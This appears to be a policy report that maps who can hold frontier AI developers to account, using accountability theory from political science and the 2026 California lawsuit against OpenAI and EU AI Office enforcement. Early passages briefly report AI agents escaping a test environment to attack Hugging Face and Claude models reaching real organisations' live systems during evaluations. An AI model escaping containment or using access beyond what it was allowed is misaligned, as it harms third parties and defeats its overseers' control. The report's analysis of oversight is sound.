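# Who can hold frontier AI developers to account: a map drawn with the accountability types of political science

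## What accountability means and who has to answer

When an AI company's model does harm, who can make the company explain itself, and who can penalize it? Political scientists call this a question of accountability and have asked it about governments for decades. The word comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to 1085, when William I made the property holders of England give a count of what they owned. Citizens now expect the authorities to answer to them, rather than the reverse. An AI company can greatly affect people who have never dealt with it, but it is not a public authority, so it is doubtful how well a vocabulary made for ministers and agencies suits it.

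The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, the handful that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's xAI. Outsiders mostly notice what these companies release, but Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that a release is the last of what may be hundreds of decisions. By then people in the company have already chosen which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to call minor. Any of these choices can affect people outside the company. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (programs that use software tools and act with little human direction) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half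 days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched some 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found first three and later four cases in which Claude models had got into the live systems of real organisations.

### Bovens's definition and its seven elements

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, an audit office or a parliament. Bovens breaks the definition into seven elements, and a relationship must have all seven to count as accountability.

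One case from the end of 2026 provides an example of each. On 16 November, Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The account below draws largely on his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which is one side's case and not a court's finding.

1. *There is an actor and a forum.* OpenAI is the actor, in the shape of two legal bodies, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The forum was at first Bonta's office. Since the suit it has also been the San Francisco Superior Court.
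2. *The actor has an obligation.* Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An obligation can also be informal, or one that the actor takes on by itself. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did the latter in September 2026 by committing the company to give outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee.
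3. *The actor has to explain and justify.* Handing over paper is not enough. California's lawyers say that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A justification would have to cover, for instance, why the company strips safeguards from its models while it experiments on them.
4. *The account concerns the actor's own conduct.* The state wants to know how OpenAI contained and watched its agents. Its lawyers have no patience with talk of "rogue" AI, since on their view anyone could have foreseen the attack.
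5. *The forum can ask questions.* A group of states had begun to do so in August, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) records. A subpoena puts the force of law behind the asking.
6. *The forum can pass judgement.* Bonta's is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public. The court will have to reach its own.
7. *The actor may face consequences.* The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, for restitution and any profits from the practices, and for court orders that would put an end to them.

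The fourth element needs more explanation because with AI it is easy to get the actor wrong. In the accountability mechanism that Kun (2025) describes in *Can AI be Accountable?*, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI. That seems right, although Kun's complaint that we cannot question or sanction today's AI makes the AI itself sound like the actor. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, list the computer as scapegoat among the old barriers to accountability in computing, in which people blame the machine as if it were a moral actor and lose sight of the humans who could answer.

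The seven elements do not require the actor to behave well. In everyday speech, calling a company "accountable" is a compliment meaning that it is open, fair and responsible. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and contrasts it with accountability as a mechanism, the arrangement by which a forum can hold an actor to account. California's lawyers mean the virtue when they write that OpenAI put growth ahead of "safety and accountability". Between 2001 and 2006, 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress had "accountability" in their titles, but most hardly used the word again, let alone defined it. People disagree about what accountable behaviour is, so the virtue is of little use for finding out who answers to whom. From here on, this report uses "accountability" to mean the mechanism.

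### Answerability and sanction

Accountability has two parts, which the political scientist Andreas Schedler named answerability and enforcement (quoted in Ackerman 2004, *Accountability & Society*). Answerability is the duty to inform others about what one is doing and to explain it. Enforcement is the capacity to impose sanctions on those who have violated their duties.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include sanctions. Some would require only reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens sides with those who include sanctions, because the possibility of one separates being held to account from a non-committal supply of information. A developer that answers a regulator fully and receives no penalty has still been through an accountability process, provided that a penalty was possible. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" because some forums reward good conduct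 and some of the most effective have no formal power to punish. An ombudsman, the official who investigates citizens' complaints, often cannot impose anything but still gets people redress. Consequences can also be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras.

The forum also does not have to impose the consequence itself. Bovens's example is the audit office, which exposes waste but has to leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency. The California case is similar, because Bonta cannot fine OpenAI himself but can ask a court to do so.

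If someone else may supply the consequence, though, any critic who publishes online might claim to be a forum. Kun gives campaigners auditing a developer and publicising the results as an example of accountability, but holds in the same chapter that there is no accountability without a sanction. These claims are consistent only if somebody acts on the publicity, or at least might. Bovens calls it an empirical question whether interest groups and citizens' panels amount to full accountability mechanisms, since they often lack the power to judge and to sanction.

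Staffan Lindberg, another political scientist, defines accountability more narrowly. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance, Lindberg holds that the forum has a right to sanction the actor for failing to inform or explain, and that no other sanction belongs to accountability. In California, Bonta complains that OpenAI let its agents attack Hugging Face and that the company then stonewalled the investigators. For Lindberg, only a penalty for the stonewalling would count as accountability, and a penalty for the attack would be ordinary law enforcement. The distinction is useful because a company can cause a disaster and still explain it fully. But the broader definition is more helpful to a person whose data the agents accessed and who wants to know who can penalize the company for the break-in.

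### Transparency, responsiveness, participation and control

Suppose a developer publishes a long safety report on a new model. Anyone may read it, but no one can require the company to say why it left out a particular test, and nothing follows if the reasons turn out to be bad. The report provides transparency, but it is not accountability by Bovens's test because the company is not answering to a forum that can question it and set consequences in motion. A forum badly needs transparency to do its work, but transparency cannot replace the forum. Cooper and colleagues likewise consider transparency necessary but insufficient for accountability. Rosenbacke and colleagues say something similar of the decision records they want laboratories to keep, arguing that if the record can change nothing, the name on it "is decoration".

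The suit against OpenAI suggests what questioning adds to publication. According to Xinhua's account of the state's case, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27. If the state's figures are right, someone who read everything OpenAI published would have known of about a third of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri, who spoke of an "extensive and transparent effort", pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, and said the state was singling OpenAI out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Both sides could be telling the truth, since a company can publish a great deal and still answer few questions.

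Responsiveness differs from accountability. Ackerman cites Bernard Manin, Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes, who define a government as responsive if it adopts the policies that citizens signal they prefer, and as accountable if citizens can tell whether it is acting in their interest and can punish it when it is not. A developer that changes a chatbot's manner because users dislike it is responsive, but it owes them no explanation, and they have not judged its conduct beyond disliking the chatbot's manner.

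Participation means having a say before a decision. In September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its own models and took public comments on it for six weeks. The commenters may have improved the code, but commenting gave them no power to question Microsoft about a model that breaks it.

Bovens distinguishes participation from accountability partly by timing, with participation coming before a policy is made and accountability after. Ackerman objects that accountability can also come first, and gives the example of American agencies, which must explain and justify a new regulation before it takes effect and defend it in court if civil society groups challenge it. The objection has some force for AI, where an explanation after the event may come too late. But the two disagree less than it seems, because Bovens allows that a parliamentary committee may make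 a minister justify a position before negotiating, and that actors who expect a bad verdict adjust their policies in advance. A developer's plan to train or release a model is already conduct, so a forum can demand reasons for it as soon as the plan exists.

Control is the widest of these notions, because it covers any means of having power over what a developer does. A chipmaker that refuses to sell to a developer exercises control without asking for an explanation, and so does a legislature that bans a type of experiment. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Rosenbacke and colleagues are asking for control when they object that, at most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They want someone to have the authority to halt a system while halting it still helps. A court that grants California the orders it wants would exercise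 some control over OpenAI, but at least four months after the agents got out.

### Principals, agents and other forums

Much accountability theory starts from the relation between a principal and an agent. (The term is unrelated to the AI agents above.) The principal hands over a task or some authority, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf. The principal calls the agent to account because the agent knows more about what it is doing and may have purposes of its own. Parliamentary government is a chain of such relations. Voters delegate to members of parliament, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and the duty to answer runs in the opposite direction. In a company, the owners are the obvious principals and the managers are their agents.

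Some scholars hold that accountability exists only within principal-agent relations. Richard Mulgan does not go that far, but he makes the forum's superior authority part of the concept. If only principals could be forums, OpenAI would owe an account to its owners but not to Hugging Face or California. Ackerman rejects the restriction, arguing that "we should not confuse sanctioning power with superior authority", since colleagues of equal rank routinely observe, judge and punish one another. Bovens's counterexamples are courts and professional associations, which hold people to account without having delegated anything to them. Kun cites an older example, though for a different purpose. In 1215, Magna Carta provided for twenty-five barons who could demand redress from the king of England and back the demand with force. The barons ranked below the king, and he was not their agent.

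A forum that has delegated nothing to an actor can still have a claim to hold it to account. A court's claim comes from the law. Cooper and colleagues suggest that harm can also justify a claim, so people whom an actor has harmed through its own fault deserve a place in the forum, as do the lawyers, advocacy groups and others who represent them. This matters a great deal for AI developers, since most of the people their decisions affect have no contract with them and own none of their shares. Governments may step in on their behalf. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in a single week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints. Political scientists classify forums as vertical, horizontal or diagonal according to their position relative to the actor,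 and Bovens adds that an actor with many forums faces "many eyes", each looking for something different.

Courts tend to hold the organisation as a whole responsible, which spares them from working out which people inside it did what. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General filed a suit that seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable along with the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the name of the person responsible for each consequential decision, and of anyone who overrode a warning, recorded before anybody acts on it. A company can pay a fine out of revenue. It is harder to say whether the threat of a personal penalty would make executives more careful in their decisions or only in what they write down.

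## Vertical, horizontal and diagonal accountability, and how far they fit a private company

Scholars have used the word "accountability" in more than a hundred ways. Lindberg (2013) sorts them largely by who answers to whom, and cautions that accountability is only one of many ways to limit the misuse of power. For governments, political scientists mostly use three types, named for the direction from which the government is held to account. Voters do so from below (vertical), courts and legislatures from beside it (horizontal), and journalists and campaigners at an angle (diagonal). This scheme has no obvious place for a private company.

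### From two types to three

O'Donnell's *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* (1998) examines countries where elections were almost the only restraint on a president. In Boris Yeltsin's Russia and Alberto Fujimori's Peru, voters chose a president who then overrode the legislature and the courts. These countries had what O'Donnell calls vertical accountability, which works mainly through elections but also through the freedoms of speech, press and association that let citizens denounce officials between elections. They lacked horizontal accountability, which requires state agencies with the legal power to act against possibly unlawful conduct by other parts of the state. These agencies include courts, legislatures, auditors and ombudsmen, and their actions range from routine checks to criminal penalties and impeachment.

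O'Donnell required the agencies to have legal power and to be willing and able to use it. Over many years he had talked with people in several countries who thought it common sense that officials should use their office to benefit themselves, their relatives and their associates. He did not think these people were crooks, and he noticed no bad conscience in them. They saw the formal rules as obstacles to get around. A country can therefore have a full set of watchdogs in law (*de jure*) but very little accountability in practice (*de facto*).

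A longer version of O'Donnell's essay appeared in 1999 in *The Self-Restraining State*, a collection that Andreas Schedler edited with Larry Diamond and Marc Plattner. The Journal of Democracy summarizes the book's theme as "The state must control itself." Schedler's general definition of accountability, which combines answerability and enforcement, would fit a developer and a court as well as it fits a minister and a parliament. Only the types of accountability add the restriction to the state.

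The press does not fit neatly into O'Donnell's two types, vertical and horizontal accountability. He grouped it with elections, although it cannot remove anyone from office. He observed that without state agencies to assign blame and penalties, press coverage may do no more than make people disaffected. Goetz and Jenkins (2001), in *Hybrid Forms Of Accountability*, examined two attempts by citizens in India to take part in overseeing public bodies, a job normally reserved for the state's own auditors. These citizens did not fit neatly into either type, because they were neither voting nor acting as one state body checking another.

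*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) takes the name "diagonal" for this middle ground from Goetz and Jenkins but widens its meaning. Goetz and Jenkins applied it to citizens in India who wanted a seat inside the oversight process. For Lührmann and colleagues, diagonal accountability covers whatever actors outside the formal political institutions, chiefly the media and civil society, contribute to holding a government to account. They prefer "diagonal" to "social" because they think its success ultimately depends on other institutions. They define vertical accountability as the population's ability to hold its government to account through elections and political parties, and horizontal accountability as the ability of legislatures, courts and other oversight bodies to do so. O'Donnell's *Horizontal Accountability* divides the horizontal bodies into those of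 "balance", broadly the three classic branches of government, and "assigned" ones with a narrower task, such as an audit office.

### How the types became numbers

Lührmann and colleagues built indices to compare accountability across countries and over time. They used data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that asks country experts to judge how institutions work in practice. The indices cover 177 polities, including territories such as Somaliland as well as countries, from 1900 to 2016. This gives 17,309 country-years, where a country-year is one polity in one year.

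No one can observe accountability itself, so the researchers treat it as a hidden quantity that shows through in things experts can rate. In its simplest form their model supposes that

rating = a + b × ξ + noise,

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the hidden level of, say, horizontal accountability in one country-year, and a and b are numbers that the model estimates for each kind of rating. If a rating rises and falls closely with the others, it tells the model a good deal about ξ. If it wanders, the model puts the wandering down to noise.

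The vertical index combines seven ratings of the quality of elections, three of the freedom and independence of parties, the share of the population with the right to vote, and whether voters elect the chief executive, directly or indirectly. The horizontal index covers how far the government complies with the courts, how independent the judges are, whether the legislature and other bodies question and investigate the executive, and whether the executive respects the constitution. The diagonal index combines fourteen ratings of the media, freedom of expression, civil society groups and public debate.

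Election quality can't be rated in a country that holds no elections. If the researchers had treated these ratings as missing, the model might have filled them in with fairly good ones. They therefore made the probability that a country holds elections depend on ξ, and tied the quality ratings to the same expression. As a result, a country without elections gets a low vertical score, and the score of a country with elections depends partly on how good they are. The researchers handle legislatures the same way in the horizontal index.

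Across the whole dataset, vertical and horizontal accountability correlate at 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect positive straight-line relation and 0 would mean no straight-line relation. Diagonal accountability correlates at 0.83 with vertical and 0.82 with horizontal. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two indices have in common, which is about half for the vertical and horizontal pair and roughly two thirds for each pair that includes the diagonal. Lührmann and colleagues had predicted this ordering, reasoning that if journalists and civil society groups inform both voters and state bodies, diagonal accountability should correlate more strongly with each of the other types than those two do with each other.

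The prediction held, but the correlations do not show that a free press makes courts bolder. A regime that tolerates critics may also tolerate judges and honest elections, and in that case all three scores would rise with its general openness. Wealth is a less likely common cause, since the three indices correlate with income per head at only 0.52 to 0.54. When Lührmann and colleagues held the overall level of accountability constant in their *Constraining Governments Online Appendix* (2020), every link between the types turned negative. Much of that is probably arithmetic, because the overall index consists of the three types, and if it stays fixed, a rise in one means a fall in another. Knowing a second type's score improved the predictions only slightly. The correlations are good evidence that the three types usually occur together, but they are little help in working out which produces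 which. Research on the order in which they develop, where the strongest horizontal bodies tend to mature last, is more useful for that.

The three types of accountability do not always occur together, especially where accountability is weak. In 2016 Iran scored comparatively high on horizontal accountability because it had fairly strong oversight bodies, though its overall score was low. Bangladesh had a weak horizontal score but a diagonal score near the world average, which Lührmann and colleagues attribute to its relatively powerful civil society. In South Africa the horizontal score began to improve in 1984 and the diagonal score in 1990, while the vertical score reached higher levels only after the 1994 elections.

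All these numbers concern a government's executive branch. The United States was in the high-scoring group in 2016, which means that other parts of the state, voters and the press could restrain a president fairly well. The score does not measure how well the same groups could restrain a technology company.

### What each type is good at

Members of the same research group had earlier compared how much each type could hurt a government through the two parts of accountability, which are bringing out information and imposing sanctions.

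| Type | Who holds the government to account | Information | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Voters and political parties | Weak | Strong |
| Diagonal | Media and civil society | Strong | Weak |
| Horizontal | Legislatures, courts and other oversight bodies | Strong | Strong |

Voters hold the heaviest sanction, since they can remove a government, but they can use it only every few years and usually know much less than the government about what it has been doing. Journalists and watchdog groups uncover and publicise information, but they have few direct means to punish anybody and depend on voters or state bodies to respond. An effective legislature or high court can both uncover information and impose sanctions, without waiting for an election. Parliaments can remove a government by a vote of no confidence, and high courts can rule against it. The Swedish National Audit Office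 and the American Government Accountability Office can examine public spending records in detail.

The ratings describe each type with all its powers, but a single body may have only some of them. An audit office can inspect accounts but cannot punish anyone. Courts can, though they generally rely on the information the parties present. O'Donnell wrote that oversight agencies are rarely effective alone. In major cases they normally depend on a court, or on a legislature willing to consider impeachment.

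The bottom row's strong ratings on both counts do not automatically carry over to state bodies that deal with AI companies, such as an attorney general or a regulator. The ratings depend on a legislature's daily dealings with its own executive and on an auditor's right to see the accounts. A state body that investigates a developer has to get that access from outside. California's lawyers had subpoenas, but complained that OpenAI sent them blog posts and redacted messages. Sanctions do not automatically carry over either, because a court can fine a company but cannot vote it out of office.

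### Two rival ways of sorting

Bovens sorts accountability by the kind of forum an actor answers to, rather than by whether it is vertical, horizontal or diagonal. Political forums are voters, elected representatives, parties and, increasingly, the media. Legal forums are courts, which Bovens considers the least ambiguous because they judge by detailed legal standards. Administrative forums are auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen. Professional forums consist of peers, such as a disciplinary tribunal where a doctor has to defend a medical error. Social forums are interest groups, charities and clients.

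Much of this applies easily to an AI developer. The San Francisco court hearing California's case is a legal forum, and an association of chatbot users would be a social forum, though a weak one. Professional accountability has a gap, because no tribunal can strike off the engineers who train frontier models. Political forums are harder to apply, because Bovens has in mind mainly the parliamentary chain of delegation, and a developer is not part of it.

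Bovens also uses the words "vertical", "diagonal" and "horizontal", but he uses them to classify why an actor gives an account. Accountability is vertical if the forum has formal power to demand an account, and horizontal if the actor gives one more or less voluntarily, as when an agency explains itself to the public out of a sense of moral duty. Accountability to auditors and ombudsmen is diagonal, because few of them can enforce anything but most report to a minister or parliament that can. The same forum can therefore be labelled vertical in one literature and horizontal in the other.

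| Forum facing a government body | Lührmann and colleagues | Bovens, by kind of forum | Bovens, by reason for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Vertical | Political | Vertical |
| Court | Horizontal | Legal | Vertical |
| Ombudsman | Horizontal | Administrative | Diagonal |
| Campaign group | Diagonal | Social | Horizontal |

Grant and Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) is about the World Bank, states, campaign groups and multinational firms, which act across borders where there is no world electorate to judge them. Its central question is who has the right to hold the powerful to account. On the delegation model, those who entrusted them with power have this right, while on the participation model, those affected by the use of that power do.

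Inside a democracy the two models seldom conflict, because the citizens who choose the government also live under its decisions, so one election satisfies both. The models do conflict at the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries. The states that created and fund the Bank delegated its powers and supervise it closely, but the poor people who live with the results of its loans had no part in that delegation. Bank officials can say that they answer to their member states while campaigners answer to nobody, and the campaigners can reply that the Bank does not answer to the people it affects. Grant and Keohane think that the two sides are using different models and that each is right on its own.

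They then list seven mechanisms. Four rely heavily on delegation: hierarchical accountability within an organisation, supervisory accountability of one organisation to another that it acts for, fiscal accountability to funders, and legal accountability to courts. The other three are forms of participation, in which the judges are investors and customers (market accountability), fellow organisations (peer accountability) or the wider public (public reputational accountability). They leave out elections because no global institution faces them.

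On this account, multinational firms are a hard case because nobody representing the world's population authorised them to act, so anyone who looks only for delegated power will overlook them. Managers do hold power delegated by shareholders, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when the firm profits at the expense of outsiders. States charter companies, so at home a company faces supervision and lawsuits. Across borders, the main checks are its customers and its reputation, which constrain a well-known brand more than an obscure supplier.

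### What writers on AI have taken from this literature

Writers on algorithms have mostly begun from Bovens, whose definition of accountability in terms of an actor and a forum fits a software company unchanged. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (Nguyen, Lins and colleagues, 2024) credits a 2020 article by Wieringa with applying the definition to algorithmic systems. In Wieringa's version, developers, decision-makers and users may each owe an account, to different forums, for the whole system or for a part such as its code. Nguyen and colleagues screened 880 articles, kept 67, and sorted the findings under six headings: what triggers the demand for an account, who has to answer, in what situation, to which forum, by what criteria and with what sanctions. This list is useful for checking that a proposal is complete, but the political scientists' types are better for showing which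 forums depend on which others.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) come closer to a map in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*. Their "ecosystem" has layers that range from technical teams and companies through markets and civil society to governments, and they hold that no single mechanism is sufficient. They argue that accountability should follow the supply chain, with frontier developers, the firms that build applications on their models, and the people who use them each answering for their own contribution. Bovens had described a similar difficulty in assigning responsibility inside public bodies, where so many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell whose it is.

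Percy and d'Avila Garcez doubt that independent board members, government hearings and political oversight, in principle society's strongest checks, work on the leading AI firms. Their only support at this point is the account of a former OpenAI board member, which is too little for so broad a verdict. But their claim does raise the question of what political oversight of a company would consist of, which the vertical and horizontal types should help answer.

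### The transfer problem

The obstacle is easiest to see as an argument with three premises.

1. Vertical, horizontal and diagonal accountability, as O'Donnell and Lührmann and colleagues use the terms, are ways of holding a government to account.
2. A relation is vertical because citizens can choose and remove the government, and horizontal because both parties to it are state bodies.
3. Nobody elects an AI developer, and a developer is not a branch of the state.

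When a developer has to answer, the relation can therefore be neither vertical nor horizontal. Diagonal accountability fits better, because a newspaper can expose a company as easily as it can expose a ministry. But much of journalists' effect on governments comes from the voters and legislators who read them, and someone else may have to punish a company.

One could avoid the argument by adopting Bovens's usage and calling any forum with formal power vertical. A court would then indisputably stand in a vertical relation to OpenAI. But the V-Dem findings would no longer apply, because Lührmann and colleagues used the term for elections and parties. Three other replies are more substantial.

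Treating the developer as if it governed has some appeal, because governments need restraining for their power over people who cannot easily escape it, and a developer may have power of that sort. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War fell into a dispute, with a $200 million contract at risk, over which of them should set the terms for using Claude, including safeguards against mass surveillance. Being in a position to argue with a defence ministry about surveillance policy makes Anthropic somewhat different from an ordinary supplier. O'Donnell's account of the types also offers some support, since he traces horizontal accountability partly to the liberal tradition, which holds that there are rights no public or private agent should violate.

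The analogy between a company and a government fails for voters and overseers. Shareholders vote, but on Grant and Keohane's argument they are a poor stand-in for an electorate, because their interests are narrower than the public's. Customers can leave, which citizens can seldom do, but they cannot vote. A safety board inside the company would not be a horizontal check in O'Donnell's sense if the company could replace its members, because he requires the overseer to be autonomous in practice from the body it oversees. Calling a company a government may also lend it an authority that no one gave it, since Grant and Keohane hold that delegation distinguishes authority from raw power.

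One approach is to hold governments to account for how they oversee developers. The actor is then a government, so the accountability types apply as they were designed to. Voters can punish politicians who leave a dangerous company alone, legislators can ask a regulator why it closed an investigation, and courts can strike down an agency's unlawful decision. The research on elections, audits and courts applies too, because it covers these relations. This approach also focuses on governments, which hold most of the legal power to compel a company.

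Its weakness is that it is indirect. A voter who is angry with a developer must first persuade a government to act, but that government may want the developer's products or its success against foreign rivals, and elections are decided on many issues besides AI. Horizontal bodies can also do little when no law exists. O'Donnell's definition covers unlawful omissions, but a legislature that never regulates AI has usually broken no law, so a court has nothing to sanction. People abroad fare worst. Grant and Keohane warn that even democratic states will favour their own citizens, and a Kenyan harmed by an American company's model has no vote in American elections.

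One option is to use only the affected-party view. This participation model needs neither an electorate nor a branch of government, and it gives the Kenyan a claim. It also fits Cooper and colleagues' view that people should have a place in the forum because they have been harmed. Grant and Keohane cite Nike, which activists criticised in the late 1990s over sweatshop labour in its contractors' factories. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but the activists held it to a standard of fairness.

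It is hard to say who counts as affected. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, affects everyone who buys petrol, and Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, every motorist could claim a say in its meetings. Frontier AI affects people at least as diffusely. Some structure has to settle who takes part and on which questions, and within a country the state provides one. Where there is no such structure, campaign groups tend to speak for the affected, though few of them answer to anyone beyond their members and donors. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil installation, claiming it held 5,000 tons of oil, and later had to admit that this was a large overestimate.

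Sanctions are also a difficulty for the affected-party view. Grant and Keohane class courts mainly under delegation, so a strict version of the view leaves only markets, peers and reputation. They qualify this by noting that legal accountability has a participatory element wherever citizens can sue, as private plaintiffs are now suing OpenAI. But the people affected then depend on a state to provide the court and enforce its judgment.

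The three types seem most useful for studying how governments are held to account for their oversight of AI developers, because the types keep their original meaning there and the evidence behind them still applies. The affected-party view is better for identifying whose complaints that oversight neglects, especially those of people in other countries. Comparing developers to governments may help explain why developers need watching, but the comparison is too loose to show who could watch them.

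From here on, vertical accountability means citizens holding their government to account, and horizontal accountability means one state body holding another to account. When a state body holds a company to account, as in Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI, that is *state oversight of developers*, which is separate from both. If California's legislature called Bonta in to explain the suit, that would be horizontal accountability, and if voters turned against him over it at the next election, that would be vertical. Diagonal accountability covers journalists and civil society whether they expose a government or a developer, because in both cases they work mostly by informing others who can punish it.

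Links to a developer can also be direct or indirect. A forum has a direct link if it can itself sanction the developer, as a court can by imposing a fine or a customer by cancelling a contract. It has an indirect link if it must persuade another forum to act, as most voters and newspapers must. Research on governments applies straightforwardly to the steps of an indirect link from voters to politicians or from a legislature to a regulator, but it can offer only an analogy for the last step, from the regulator to the company.

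## State bodies that can penalise a developer

In the European Union, one institution can demand answers from a developer and punish it without going to court first. In the United States, an attorney general, the chief law officer of a state, can investigate a company and sue it, but only a judge can make it pay or stop. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so the states rely on their own laws. A few of these are new laws on AI. The rest are much older statutes and judge-made law, written to deal with charities, dishonest traders and public nuisances.

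### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

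These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For that year, developers had obligations to a forum that could question and judge them but could only warn them of future penalties. The AI Office spent the year holding "technical compliance dialogues", as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), found the office very cooperative in this period. Praise from the regulated side could mean that the talks worked or that they were undemanding. The Commission still prefers dialogue and reserves its new powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

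The new powers come in steps. Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. Article 93 then allows it to request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a company that does not comply with its requests.

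The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling for a fine:

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million.

The ceiling is 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the grounds for a fine, which include breaking the Act's rules, refusing access to a model, and failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly. The Act therefore includes the only kind of penalty that Lindberg's narrow definition counts, a penalty for failing to inform or explain. The Commission can impose such a penalty without proving that a model was dangerous.

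The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. On 1 September it said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). It did not name the companies, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

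Not all the companies that received requests had to explain their safety practices. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. The companies asked about copyright had published no summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The AI Office sent no request to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. A company's absence from the list therefore does not show that it had satisfied the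 office, or that the office had overlooked it.

According to Virkkunen, a company that does not reply to the Commission's request receives another, and risks a fine if it does not answer that one either. In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies that had to supply information, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened a formal investigation into either company, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

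The office's capacity may limit it more than its legal powers do. Some months before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser. Forty people can review written answers to a questionnaire, but they probably could not evaluate several laboratories' models at once, since each laboratory may release a new model within months.

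The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can punish a company for what a model does during testing. Most of the decisions that Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about are made before a release, so a broad reading of the exemption would prevent the Commission from penalising companies for many of them.

### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

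These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

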